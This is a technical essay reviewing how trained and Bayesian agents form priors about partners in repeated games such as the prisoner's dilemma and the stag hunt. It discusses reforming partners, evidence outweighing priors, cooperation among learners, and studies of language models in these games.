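This is the trap described earlier, in which training discourages exploration before the agent has learned to use what it finds. The same can happen with testing a partner. For example, an agent might run the one-point test from the last section with 21 rounds to follow and a 10 per cent belief that the partner has switched to tit-for-tat. If the agent always responds to a cooperative reply by cooperating from then on, it gains 1 point on average from the test. If it always responds by defecting to the end, it loses 0.8 points on average. Testing therefore lowers the agent's average score if it responds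 correctly less than 44 per cent of the time.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, report a more hopeful result for a transformer trained on three-lever slot machines with no bonus for exploring. Each machine stayed the same for an average of 30 pulls. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best lever, the agent scored 0.70, against 0.61 for Thompson sampling. When the machine changed after nearly every pull, or the agent's memory was very short, exploring no longer helped and the agent lost most of its score.

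This does not contradict Norman and Clune. No lever in Rentschler and Roberts' machines is known to be safe, so an agent gives up less by trying an unfamiliar one. Their agent was also trained on records of random play, so it saw the results of every lever regardless of what it would have chosen, and could not start avoiding exploration before it had learned to use it. Thompson sampling is also not the Bayes-optimal policy, so beating it doesn't show that the agent had reached the optimum.

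Their random data may be part of a remedy, similar to Ortega and colleagues' suggestion to begin training with random actions. Norman and Clune train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit, then combine them. The combined policy explores for a fixed number of episodes and then stops permanently, so it would need changing for a partner that might reform later.

Designers can also reward an agent for identifying a hidden fact. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, trained transformers to choose queries that would reveal such a fact, for example which lever is best. Their agents were about as efficient at gathering information as specialised algorithms. But an agent with this goal would test a partner to learn its type even when the test lost more points than the answer would gain, which a Bayes-optimal agent in the prisoner's dilemma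 would not do.

These results are a reason to trust the Bayesian account more in the stag hunt, where the agent only has to watch its partner, than in the prisoner's dilemma, where it has to test its partner. An agent that never tests a partner might have learned from its training pool that partners don't reform. It might also have trained with many partners that do reform, but failed to learn to test them. The plain recurrent agent's shortfall in Treasure Hunt shows that training can fail to find a better policy even when one is attainable.

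### Beyond the training distribution

The argument about averages does not cover histories that cannot occur in training, and neither Genewein and colleagues nor Dudley and colleagues tested such a history at the trained length. Any coin that is not completely one-sided can produce any sequence of zeros and ones, so every test sequence had some probability under the training prior and the exact algorithm's prediction was always defined. But if the training pool contains only partners that never slip and never change, a single unexpected move can leave Bayes' rule undefined.

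Theories that treat language models as Bayesian players need to assume that this problem does not arise. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes such models as "as if Bayesian", citing evidence from repeated, stationary environments. It assumes that the agent gives nonzero probability to anything that can actually happen in the game.

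Some designers program in the possibility that a partner will change. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains an agent to respond well to many partner strategies, then uses an algorithm called fixed-share to infer during play which strategy the partner is using. Fixed-share moves a little weight between the strategies in every round, much as the switching rate h did in the earlier calculations, so no strategy stays ruled out. This lets the agent follow a partner that switches. Because the algorithm supplies the allowance for switching, the result does not show what the agent would have learned about switching from training alone.

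### Language models and an opponent that switches

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested language models against an opponent that changes strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompt gave the rules and the history of play, and the model chose to cooperate or defect. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the other player 0. Games either lasted 50 rounds or ended at random, with a 5 per cent chance of stopping after each round. Each pairing played 20 games.

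When a cooperative opponent switched to defecting, the models' rate of cooperation dropped immediately by about 20 per cent and then slowly recovered. When the opponent switched to a mixture of cooperation and defection, the rate fluctuated by about 5 per cent and gradually settled. Cooperating more with an opponent that is still defecting is a mistake, so the slow recovery is not clear evidence of forgiveness. Singh and colleagues also plot the opposite switch, from defecting to cooperating, which corresponds to a reformed partner, but they do not discuss it.

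Ten people also played. According to the paper's table, they took 5.4 rounds to recover after a switch, and the best model took 3.7. But the introduction describes the models as slower than people. The text also reports that people cooperated more after the switch, while the table gives 62 per cent for people and 67 per cent for the model. The table gives the model 4.25 points a round against opponents that never switched, but the model cooperated in 81 per cent of those rounds, which allows at most 3.4 points a round under the stated rules. The drop after betrayal is plausible, but these numbers are too inconsistent to support fine comparisons.

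Even perfect data of this kind would not reveal the models' prior. Nobody knows how often the partners in a language model's training data reformed, or even what should count as a partner there. The wording of the prompt also affects play, and Singh and colleagues chose theirs from several because it gave the most consistent results.

Very different priors can also produce the same response to a single switch. In the stag hunt, an agent that thinks both types slip 5 per cent of the time, with h at 0.0001, trusts a reformed partner again after 4 good rounds. So does an agent that thinks they slip 15 per cent of the time, with h at 0.01. The second agent considers reform a hundred times more likely, but it learns less from each good move and needs to be more confident before it hunts stag. An agent that dislikes being exploited could also wait 4 rounds under another prior.

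Other studies of language models have found mixed results on how the models treat a partner's past behavior. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two firms choose how much to produce. The experimenters made one firm overproduce in round 6, and the model controlling the other retaliated by raising its own output. When the first firm cut its output in round 7, the model returned to the cooperative level at once. One bad round is much weaker evidence against a partner than twenty, so a Bayesian learner would forgive quickly here under many priors.

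*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model's beliefs directly. The researchers had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed opponents. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they measured the probabilities it gave to the types of opponent and to its own next move. The model usually formed its belief about the opponent before it decided whether to cooperate or defect.

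Against tit-for-tat, the model ended almost half the rounds with the wrong belief. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook the opponent for an always-defector and kept defecting, a trap that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues called shadowing. Some of these beliefs were reasonable, because the model could see only the last ten rounds and ten mutual defections fit both types equally well. But in 94.6 per cent of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong belief, the model had held the right one earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it, which an exact Bayesian would not do while rereading the same history.

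*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares changes in models' beliefs with those that Bayes' rule prescribes, including in 800 repeated games where the opponent's type is hidden. Models can update in an approximately Bayesian way, but the approximation gets worse as the interaction gets longer. If a partner reforms after many bad rounds, the change therefore comes when models follow Bayes' rule less closely.

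### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared meta-trained agents with an exact Bayes-optimal policy when their partners switch type. Existing work covers parts of this. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) report over 1,800 training and evaluation runs with learning rules that were themselves learned, and in some runs they reset the partner halfway through training. But their agents adapt by changing their weights, and the paper compares the learned rules with other learning algorithms.

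*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) uses nearly the right sequence of events. One of the partners an agent can choose behaves well for 80 rounds, betrays the agent for 40, then behaves well for another 80. After the reform, the six kinds of agent chose this partner 53 to 68 per cent of the time. In the runs where they returned to it, they took 3.5 to 14.5 rounds on average to do so. The designers of active inference agents specify how the agents update their beliefs, so these delays reflect the designers' choices rather than the frequencies in a training pool.

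The comparison would be feasible for a small game. In the stag hunt with one-way reform, the exact policy only compares the belief that the partner is now reliable with a threshold. Researchers could train agents on pools that differ only in h, pair each agent with a partner that reforms after twenty bad rounds, and count the good rounds the agent needs before it hunts stag.

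## Whether the prior still matters once the agent has evidence

Even if a trained agent follows the prior set by its training pool, that prior might matter little. Every round brings new evidence, and after enough rounds two agents that started with different beliefs may make the same predictions. If so, a designer's mistake about the frequencies in the pool would hurt the agent for only a few rounds. This is correct for one kind of error, and the proof is short.

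### The case for evidence

A Bayesian predictor gives a sequence of moves τ the probability P(τ), which is a sum with one term for each type. The sum can't be smaller than the term for the partner's true type, θ*:

P(τ) ≥ P(θ*) × P(τ | θ*)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives a bound that Ortega and colleagues cite from the literature on prediction:

(total log loss of the Bayesian) − (total log loss of a predictor that knows the type) ≤ log(1/P(θ*))

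The bound holds for every sequence and any length of play. If the prior gave the true type a probability of 0.001, the total extra loss is at most 6.9 nats, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. Giving even odds on a move gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so this maximum is about the same as the extra loss from giving even odds on ten moves that the informed predictor predicted with certainty. Over a hundred rounds, the maximum averages 0.07 nats a round.

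Since a type can be any rule, the bound also covers partners that reform. Consider a stag hunt where players slip one time in twenty, half the partners are unreliable at the start, and h is the chance that a partner changes in any round. With h = 0.01, the prior probability of a partner that starts out unreliable and reforms in round 21 is about 0.004, so the agent loses at most 5.5 nats compared with a predictor that knew when the partner would reform. Even with h at one in a million, the limit is only 14.5 nats. With h = 0, no type in the prior fits, and the loss grows with the length of the bad run. If the partner hunts hare 20 times and then always hunts stag, the loss reaches about 60 nats, and after 200 hares it would reach about 590.

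The best-known result suggesting that evidence can outweigh the prior comes from game theory. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players in an infinitely repeated game who start with beliefs about each other's strategies. If these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, Bayesian updating eventually makes their predictions of play accurate. If the players also choose best replies to their beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

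Albrecht and colleagues extend the result about prediction to a single Bayesian agent whose partner need not be Bayesian. If the partner's type is fixed and the agent's prior gives it positive probability, the agent's forecasts of future play eventually come within any given margin of error and stay there.

The agent may never learn which type of partner it has. In the earlier example, the partner may respond to a defection by defecting for ever, with a chance of 10 per cent in one version and 50 per cent in the other. If the agent starts with even odds and its first defection triggers this response, the odds become five to one in favour of the second version. They stay there because both versions now always defect. The agent's forecasts are perfect and its remaining uncertainty is harmless, but it has lost the partner's cooperation.

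### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is that a player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies. A simpler condition that guarantees this is a "grain of truth", which means that the prior gives some probability, however small, to the partner's actual strategy. The rest can be spread in any way.

An exact Bayesian whose prior matches the training pool meets this condition whenever its partner comes from the pool. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, explains why no prior can allow for every possible partner. Whatever rule an agent uses to predict its partner, some partner does the opposite. That partner cooperates whenever the rule gives cooperation a probability of one half or less, and defects otherwise, so the prediction is off by at least a half in every round.

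The difficulty gets worse when both players choose best replies. Nachbar's example is matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin, and gives each possibility some probability. Either player could learn to predict any of these strategies. But the best reply is to watch the other player's first move and then settle on the side that beats it, which is not one of the three strategies. If both do this, the same pair of moves repeats from round 2 onwards, and one player keeps losing while remaining certain that the other is tossing a coin.

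Nachbar proves that in many repeated games, if beliefs are diverse enough, each player picks a strategy that the other was certain it would not use. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a clearer version of the argument. In these games, every strategy has an "evil twin", a strategy for the partner that would make the player's own strategy a mistake if the player learned to predict it. So a player whose beliefs include the evil twin, and who could learn to predict it, can't be playing its best reply. In one such model, Nachbar writes, it is as if each player were "certain that he were more sophisticated than his opponent".

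Nachbar's theorem does not undermine Kalai and Lehrer in games where one action is at least as good as the other whatever the partner does, such as the prisoner's dilemma. It does apply to the stag hunt if the players care little enough about the future. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar's requirement is too strong, because players only need to be able to learn the play that best replies produce. The evil twin often harms itself as well, so a partner that chose its own best replies would never play that way. Norman shows that players can learn what they need to in many coordination games, the family that includes the stag hunt, but the problem remains in matching pennies.

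Some sets of strategies are large enough to avoid the problem. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed one that contains every strategy a computer could carry out, together with the Bayes-optimal replies to a wide range of priors over the set. This shows that the condition can hold for very general players, but the construction is far from anything a designer could train. Leike and colleagues also found that Bayes-optimal agents that don't know the rules of their environment may never come to act optimally.

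For a meta-trained agent, the objection applies mainly when the partner is also adapting. The fixed partners used by Weis and colleagues respond only to the previous round, but an agent that has learned to play well against them keeps track of the whole game. If two agents trained only with these fixed partners played each other, each would face a partner more complex than any its prior allowed for.

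Even a grain of truth on both sides doesn't ensure cooperation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which two Bayes-optimal agents meet this condition and therefore converge to an equilibrium. They either cooperate forever or, after some time, both defect forever, and they predict each other correctly in both cases. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy similarly warn that players may converge to a poor equilibrium.

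### Good predictions and low scores

The bound of log(1/P) limits how badly an agent predicts, but it doesn't determine how many points the agent earns. Suppose, for example, that an agent plays a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma with no slips, and its partner is one of two types. One type always defects, and the other cooperates until the agent defects, then defects for good.

Cooperating in the first round loses 1 point against the always-defector and leads to 100 points against the other type. Defecting first earns 0 against the always-defector and 2 against the other type. The agent should therefore cooperate if the chance of meeting the other type is above about 1 per cent. An agent that puts this chance at half a per cent defects. If its partner cooperates in the first round, the agent can identify the partner's type and predicts every later move correctly. Its extra log loss is 5.3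 nats, all from round 1, but it has also lost 98 points that later evidence cannot recover.

In that example the evidence comes too late, but in others the agent never gets it. In the earlier example with 50 rounds left, an agent that gives tit-for-tat a 1 per cent chance doesn't test its partner and defects to the end. The partner then defects too, whether it is playing always defect or tit-for-tat, so the agent's extra log loss is zero even if its partner would have cooperated. An agent that started from 3 per cent would have tested its partner and found out whether it would cooperate.

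Kalai and Lehrer's theorem allows for this outcome. It guarantees correct forecasts only of the play that actually takes place, so an agent can still be wrong about how its partner would have responded to a different move. If a reformed partner is waiting for the agent to cooperate first, the forecast that matters is how the partner would respond to cooperation.

### An experiment with ten priors

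The fullest test of how much the starting probabilities matter in practice is *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types*. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy used all 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from 1 to 4 without ties. The players agree on the best outcome in 21 of these games and disagree in the other 57.

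Their agent updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule and planned a limited number of moves ahead. In each play it had a list of ten possible types for its partner. Nine were random and the tenth was the true one, so the agent always had a grain of truth. Albrecht and colleagues generated the types in three ways:

- Leaders, followers and triggers aim for a particular sequence of outcomes. If the agent departs from it, a leader punishes the agent, a follower carries on from a random point, and a trigger agent switches permanently to the action with the best guaranteed payoff.
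- Decision trees, which a genetic algorithm bred, choose an action from the agent's last three moves.
- Small neural networks, also bred by a genetic algorithm, take in both players' last two moves and give a probability for each action.

The agent faced three kinds of opponent. The first was a randomly generated type, which it played for 100 rounds. The second, a "fictitious player", treated the agent's past moves as draws from fixed frequencies and played the best reply, for 10,000 rounds. The third did the same but kept separate frequencies for each outcome of the previous round. The agent played each game ten times against each opponent. For the two learning opponents, the researchers left out games in which the opponent had an action that was always better, including the prisoner's dilemma.

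They compared ten priors. Four of them favour types that promise some kind of good result over the first five rounds if the agent plays optimally. These priors raise the promised payoff to the tenth power, so a type that promises 4 points a round to the player in question starts out about 18 times as likely as one that promises 3. The table shows how the priors performed against the uniform one:

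| Prior | Types it favours | Results compared with the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | None | – |
| Random | A random half; the others get 0.0001 each | No consistent difference |
| Utility | Those that promise the agent a high payoff | Higher payoffs for the agent |
| Stackelberg | Those that promise the partner a high payoff | Higher payoffs for the partner, and a higher sum and product of the two payoffs |
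| Welfare | Those that promise a high sum of payoffs | Similar to Stackelberg, but less consistent |
| Fairness | Those that promise a high product of payoffs | Similar to Stackelberg, but less consistent |
| Four further priors | Those that limit the loss from planning against the wrong type, for each of the four goals above | Similar to the prior with the same goal |

The agent often identified the true type within 3 to 5 rounds, and in most cases within 20. Yet its long-run payoffs differed between priors for every family of types and every kind of opponent, and many of the differences were statistically significant. Albrecht and colleagues explain that different priors led to different opening moves, and the partner's responses to those moves had already changed the course of play by the time the agent identified the partner's type.

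The prior mattered less when an agent planned far enough ahead to see that its opening had been a mistake and steer play back towards a better outcome. But a modest increase in planning could make the prior matter more. An agent that looks only a move or two ahead may see no difference between the types and open the same way under any prior. One that looks slightly further sees a difference, so its opening depends on which type it thinks is more likely.

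The random prior gives some support to the sceptics. In about half the plays, it would have given the true type a probability of 0.0001 instead of the uniform prior's 0.1, but this had no consistent effect on the results. The results depended more on whether the prior leaned towards a particular kind of partner. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. An agent that expects a partner it can do well with chooses its first moves accordingly. It gets the good outcome if it is right, and otherwise soon finds out and adjusts. They conclude that an algorithm could choose the prior to suit the designer's goal.

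Some of this advantage probably comes from the agent's limited planning. Against a randomly generated opponent, each of the ten types was equally likely to be the true one, so the uniform prior was correct. An agent that planned to the end of the game could not have earned more on average with any other prior. If the utility prior did better there, it was compensating for the limited planning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prior can have effects long after the agent has identified its partner, but weaker evidence about how large these effects would be for a Bayes-optimal agent. It also does not test errors in the switching rate, because all the types on the list were fixed.

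### Initial probabilities and switching rates

A prior over partners that can change includes the probability that the partner starts out as a given type and the switching rate, h. If the partner's type is fixed, the initial probability enters the calculation only once, and the evidence from later moves soon outweighs it. In the stag hunt, two or three clear moves are enough to cancel a thousandfold error in the initial odds.

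The agent applies the switching rate again in every round, so after a long run of hares its belief settles at the low level described earlier, which depends on h and not on the initial probability. An agent that was initially 99.9 per cent sure of its partner reaches that level only two or three rounds later than one that started from even odds.

The log loss shows the same contrast. If the prior probability of the partner's true type is a hundred times too low, the agent loses at most 4.6 nats more in total than it would with the right probability, however long the game. If the partner instead switches between reliable and unreliable at a rate of 0.01 and the agent's prior puts the rate at 0.0001, the extra loss is at most 0.036 nats a round on average. The limit on the total extra loss therefore keeps growing, from about 4 nats after a hundred rounds to 36 after a thousand.

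An agent could learn the rate during play if its prior allowed for several rates, as it would if the designer varied the rate across partners in the pool. But learning the rate is slow. Suppose the rate is either 0.01 or 0.001, and the agent sees every switch as it happens. If the true rate is 0.01, the agent needs about 210 rounds, with two switches on average, to get as much evidence about the rate as a single stag gives about the partner's type. Telling 0.01 from 0.02 equally well takes about 940 rounds and nine switches. Learning takes even longer in a real game because the agent has to infer the switches from noisy moves. A hundred-round game with one reform is therefore too short for the agent to correct much of an error in h, and the reform is over before the agent can use what it has learned.

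Uncertainty about the rate also changes how an agent treats a partner that has defected for a long time. If rates of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent a round are equally likely at first, the average is about 0.5 per cent. The longer the partner goes without reforming, the more likely the lower rate becomes, so the average falls to 0.46 per cent after 20 rounds of defection and 0.13 per cent after 200. In the stag hunt, this delays forgiveness by less than a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the agent has to test its partner, the wait between tests becomes three or four times as long. An agent that stops testing also gets no further evidence about the rate unless the partner cooperates first.

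Evidence therefore outweighs the prior about how common each fixed type is, provided that the training pool contains the type, the agent can see revealing moves without giving up reward, and it can still recover from a bad opening. Under those conditions, designers can get the proportions of the pool badly wrong with little harm. They need to be more careful about how often partners change, because a partner that reforms does so only once or twice in a game. That is too few changes for the agent to learn the rate during play, so it has to rely on the rate it learned in training.

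## Where the prior comes from when the partners are learning too

If designers fix the training pool before training starts, they also fix how often the agent meets each kind of partner, and its prior should match those frequencies. But agents often train alongside other agents that are still learning, so the mix of partners changes during training. Weis and colleagues combine the two situations in their experiment, where each learner plays half its games against fixed partners and half against another learner.

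### Two ways to train on one pool

Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks with two algorithms. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method that makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the network predicted. A2C treats the partner as part of the environment.

They designed the other algorithm, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), themselves. It works in a cycle:

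1. A network trains on records of 200,000 games between randomly drawn fixed players. It learns to predict the next observation, action and reward.
2. The agent plays, using the network as a simulator. For each possible move it samples ways the next 15 rounds could go and averages the total reward, Q. It then picks a move with probability proportional to the network's own prediction of that move, multiplied by exp(0.01 × Q).
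3. The 20,000 games played in this way join the records of all earlier games.
4. A new network, with random starting weights, trains on the enlarged collection. The cycle runs for 30 phases.

Each phase changes behaviour only a little. If one move is expected to earn 10 points more than the other over the 15 rounds, the multiplier raises the odds of choosing it by about 11 per cent. The next network then learns to predict this slightly better play, and the agent improves on it again.

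The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms, averaged over ten random starts. Weis and colleagues then changed the set-up in two ways, and each change led to mutual defection. In one, they gave the agent its partner's cooperation probabilities at the start of the game, or a row of zeros if the partner was a learner. In the other, they removed the fixed partners, so each agent trained only with another learner.

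For PPI, removing the fixed partners also meant replacing the 200,000 opening games with random moves, so we can't tell from that result which change mattered. A2C has no opening games, and it also ended up defecting.

### Extortion

To explain why a pool of random fixed partners would make two learners cooperate with each other, Weis and colleagues adapt an argument from *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024). The argument starts from extortion, in which a player makes cooperation only just worthwhile for a partner that adapts.

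Suppose an extorter cooperates 70 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gains an average of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points in the next round. The partner's best reply is therefore to cooperate in every round except the last. It then earns 0.4 points a round, while the extorter earns 1.3.

Refusing these terms could be worthwhile if the extorter would eventually offer better ones. But the fixed partners in this pool never change their probabilities, so an agent that is Bayes-optimal for them has a prior that rules out partners that change. It therefore accepts any terms that beat mutual defection, which makes it easy to extort.

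Weis and colleagues tested the explanation in stages. They trained an agent only on the fixed partners, froze its weights, and then trained a new agent only against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, earning about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. The PPI extorter earned more than its partner, but less than the 1 point a round it would have earned from steady mutual cooperation. The A2C extorter's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues think it had found a complex strategy aimed at the particular network it faced.

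Weis and colleagues then trained two extorters against each other. Within a game, each one's attempts to extort pushed the other to cooperate more, and the weight updates reinforced this. The PPI pairs moved towards cooperation. The A2C pairs did so at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, depending on the random start. Weis and colleagues attribute the collapses to unstable training. They ran this test with five random starts for A2C and ten for PPI.

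The staged tests show that each step can happen. Games from early in the mixed training look similar, in that agents of both kinds try to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperation then rises. On this account, identity labels prevent cooperation because an agent told who its partner is has nothing to work out during the game, so its partner has no adaptation to exploit.

The label result may also have a simpler explanation. With labels, a network can learn one policy for fixed partners and another for learners, and two learners that both defect have no reason to try anything else. Without labels, the agent must open the same way with everyone, so any trial cooperation it learned from fixed partners carries over to games with learners. The published tests don't distinguish this explanation from extortion.

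### Whether learners need fixed partners to cooperate

Weis and colleagues used a single payoff table, in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out when simple learners that remember only the last round can sustain cooperation without any fixed partners. The cooperative strategy that their learners acquired most reliably was Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round. If cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, Pavlov is stable when

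γ > c / (b − c)

Here γ is the weight, below 1, that the learner gives to a reward one round later. A learner that defects against Pavlov gains c at once, then loses b − c in a round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. With b = 2 and c = 1, the unweighted gain and loss are equal, so the learner benefits from defecting at any γ below 1. With b = 3 and c = 1, defecting leaves the learner worse off if γ is above one half.

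The payoffs may therefore partly explain why Weis and colleagues' learners defected without fixed partners. The formula doesn't apply to them directly because their networks remember the whole game, but a test with b = 3 would show whether the mixed pool is still necessary when cooperation is easier to sustain.

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), populations sustained cooperation at lower benefit-to-cost ratios when their members' learning speeds varied more. For a given ratio and amount of variation, populations of 1,000 nearly always reached the same outcome, while populations of 10 gave mixed results. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), agents could choose whom to play. Mutual cooperation became common even when they did not know their partners' identities, partly because cooperators chose one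 another.

Neither study repeats Weis and colleagues' experiment, and as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or critique of it. The experiment was also smaller than VentureBeat implied by describing the method as training an "LLM agent". The networks had a 128-number internal state and played only the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### The pool as a prior

Weis and colleagues do not describe their pool as a prior. The reading that follows is an inference from the set-up they published.

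In the fixed half, the switching rate h is zero. Drawing every probability uniformly makes familiar strategies very rare. A random partner's four response probabilities all fall within 0.1 of tit-for-tat's with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the same holds for always defect.

Uniform sampling also favours defection. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability u after both players cooperated and with probability v after only the agent did. If the agent cooperates in every round, the partner's long-run rate of cooperation is

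v / (1 − u + v)

A similar formula, using the partner's other two probabilities, gives its cooperation rate when the agent always defects. With these payoffs, always cooperating earns more than always defecting only if it raises the partner's cooperation rate by more than one half. When the partner's probabilities are drawn uniformly, about 7 per cent of fixed partners meet this condition. Averaged over all fixed partners, always defecting earns 1 point a round and always cooperating earns nothing. Partners that rewarded cooperation were therefore too rare in the pool to explain why the learners cooperated.

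Yet the same pool gives an agent a good reason to test a partner that defects. About one fixed partner in 40 would defect for 20 rounds against an agent that also kept defecting. Because the trainer draws each response separately, those 20 rounds contain no information about how the partner would respond to cooperation. About half of these partners would return cooperation often enough to make steady cooperation better than mutual defection. A Bayes-optimal agent would therefore try cooperating before 20 rounds had passed.

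If the partner fails the tests and later reforms, the agent is slow to recognise the change. Suppose that five times the agent has cooperated while the partner defected, and each time the partner defected again in the next round. The agent's estimate of the chance that the partner will cooperate after such a round falls from one half to one seventh. With h at zero, it takes five cooperative replies in the same situation to bring the estimate back to one half.

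The learner half of the pool is different because learners adapt within a game. Early in training, a learner may start by trying to extort its partner and then cooperate more, which looks somewhat like reform to the partner. So the pool may contain partners that seem to reform, even though nobody added them deliberately. Such partners should become rare again once learners cooperate from the first round.

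The two algorithms also keep different amounts of the past. A2C updates its weights on current games, so its pool at any moment is half fixed partners and half learners as they are then. PPI trains each new network on everything so far. If half of each batch is against learners, the network in the last phase trains on these games:

| Source of games | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opening games between fixed players | 200,000 | 26% |
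| Later games against fixed partners | 290,000 | 37% |
| Later games against learners, from all earlier phases | 290,000 | 37% |

Only 10,000 of these games, or 1.3 per cent, are against the most recent learners. The prior of a PPI agent should therefore be closer to an average over the whole training run, including the early phases when learners were less cooperative. An A2C agent has trained most recently with learners that mostly cooperate. The two agents could cooperate equally well with their usual partners and still respond differently to one that defects for twenty rounds and then starts cooperating. Weis and colleagues did not test such a partner.

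### Agents that predict themselves

A learning partner also creates a circular problem for a Bayesian agent. The partner's policy depends on what it expects the agent to do, so the agent must predict a partner that is predicting it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from the same Google team, addresses this problem with embedded Bayesian agents, which predict their own actions as well as everything else in the game.

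Unlike an ordinary Bayesian agent, an embedded agent updates its beliefs on its own actions as well as its partner's. If it thinks its partner may be similar to itself, its choice to cooperate is evidence that the partner is cooperating in the same round.

The paper considers two identical agents that give no weight to future rewards. They always defect if they are ordinary Bayesians. If they are embedded, each initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and 1 − α to the other's policy being drawn independently from a large class of deterministic policies.

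Let w be the probability the agent currently assigns to its partner being a copy of it. A copy always makes the same move as the agent, so the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will cooperate is w higher if the agent cooperates than if it defects. The agent gains 2 points when its partner cooperates and loses 1 point by cooperating itself, so it cooperates when 2w is greater than 1, which means w is greater than one half.

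At first the agents defect, but each round in which their moves match makes a copy more likely. After k rounds of mutual defection, the odds that the partner is a copy are

α : (1 − α) × m

where m is the probability that a policy drawn from the class would have defected in all k rounds against a defector. Suppose m halves with each round until it reaches 5 per cent, the share of policies that would go on defecting for ever. If α is 10 per cent, the agents need m to fall below one ninth. This takes four rounds, and from the fifth they always cooperate. If α is 4 per cent, m never falls far enough and they always defect. Evidence accumulates in both cases, but the prior decides where it leads.

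Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects matter, and an agent's move can't influence its partner's simultaneous move. Under evidential decision theory, what the action reveals also matters. The paper adopts the evidential view, partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and partly because it fits networks that predict actions and observations together.

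PPI uses such a network, and its training data could produce this kind of evidence by accident. Both learners may defect often in games from early phases and cooperate in games from late ones. A network trained on all of these games could treat the agent's own cooperation as a sign that the game resembles a late one, and so predict that the partner will cooperate too. This might account for some of the cooperation between PPI agents, but it can't explain the A2C result, because A2C doesn't plan with such predictions.

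### Equilibrium in place of a fixed prior

If the partners' policies depend on the agent's, there is no fixed prior for the agent to be optimal against. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces that standard with a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of play and each model correctly predicts the play that actually takes place.

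The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents in an infinitely repeated game get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium. The proof requires a grain of truth, which now means an agent's prior must give some probability to the actual combination of its own policy and everyone else's. The prior must also give some probability to every possible history, so that the agent can assess moves it would never make.

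In their analysis of PPI, Weis and colleagues define a related idea, the predictive equilibrium. A PPI agent's predictions determine its play, and its play produces the data for its next predictions. This cycle is in equilibrium when each agent's network is the best available predictor of the games that result from using it. If the predictions are perfect, the equilibrium corresponds to a subjective embedded equilibrium. Weis and colleagues prove that weaker versions exist, such as one in which small changes to the weights don't improve the predictions, but they don't prove that training reaches any of these equilibria. The definition also concerns games played with the current networks, whereas the networks in the experiment trained mostly on older games.

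These equilibria constrain behaviour much less than a known prior does. In the embedded agents' example, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibria. The paper proves that when agents must also learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. An agent that believes cooperating would be disastrous may defect for ever, and so never find out that it is wrong.

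A stag hunt shows why the designers' sampling code can't determine the prior when the partners are also learning. If every learner hunts stag, the best reply is to hunt stag, and the same holds for hare. Either pool therefore sustains itself, and chance events early in training may decide which one develops.

The argument about averages still applies to any pool that stays the same for long enough. If the learners have stopped changing by the end of training, and training has found the best policy for the pool they form, the finished agent is close to Bayes-optimal for that final pool. This is the strongest version of the original view that still holds, and Weis and colleagues did not measure how close their agents came to being Bayes-optimal. To know the agent's prior, a designer would need both the final learners and the sampling code, or would have to infer the prior from the agent's behaviour.

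Some pools never settle. In one of Geng and colleagues' simulations, learners chose among strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. The population began as a random mixture, passed through always defecting and tit-for-tat, and reached a generous form of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection. It then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, always cooperating, and doing the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent throughout, so a designer watching only the cooperation rate would not notice that the pool, and with it the prior, was still changing.

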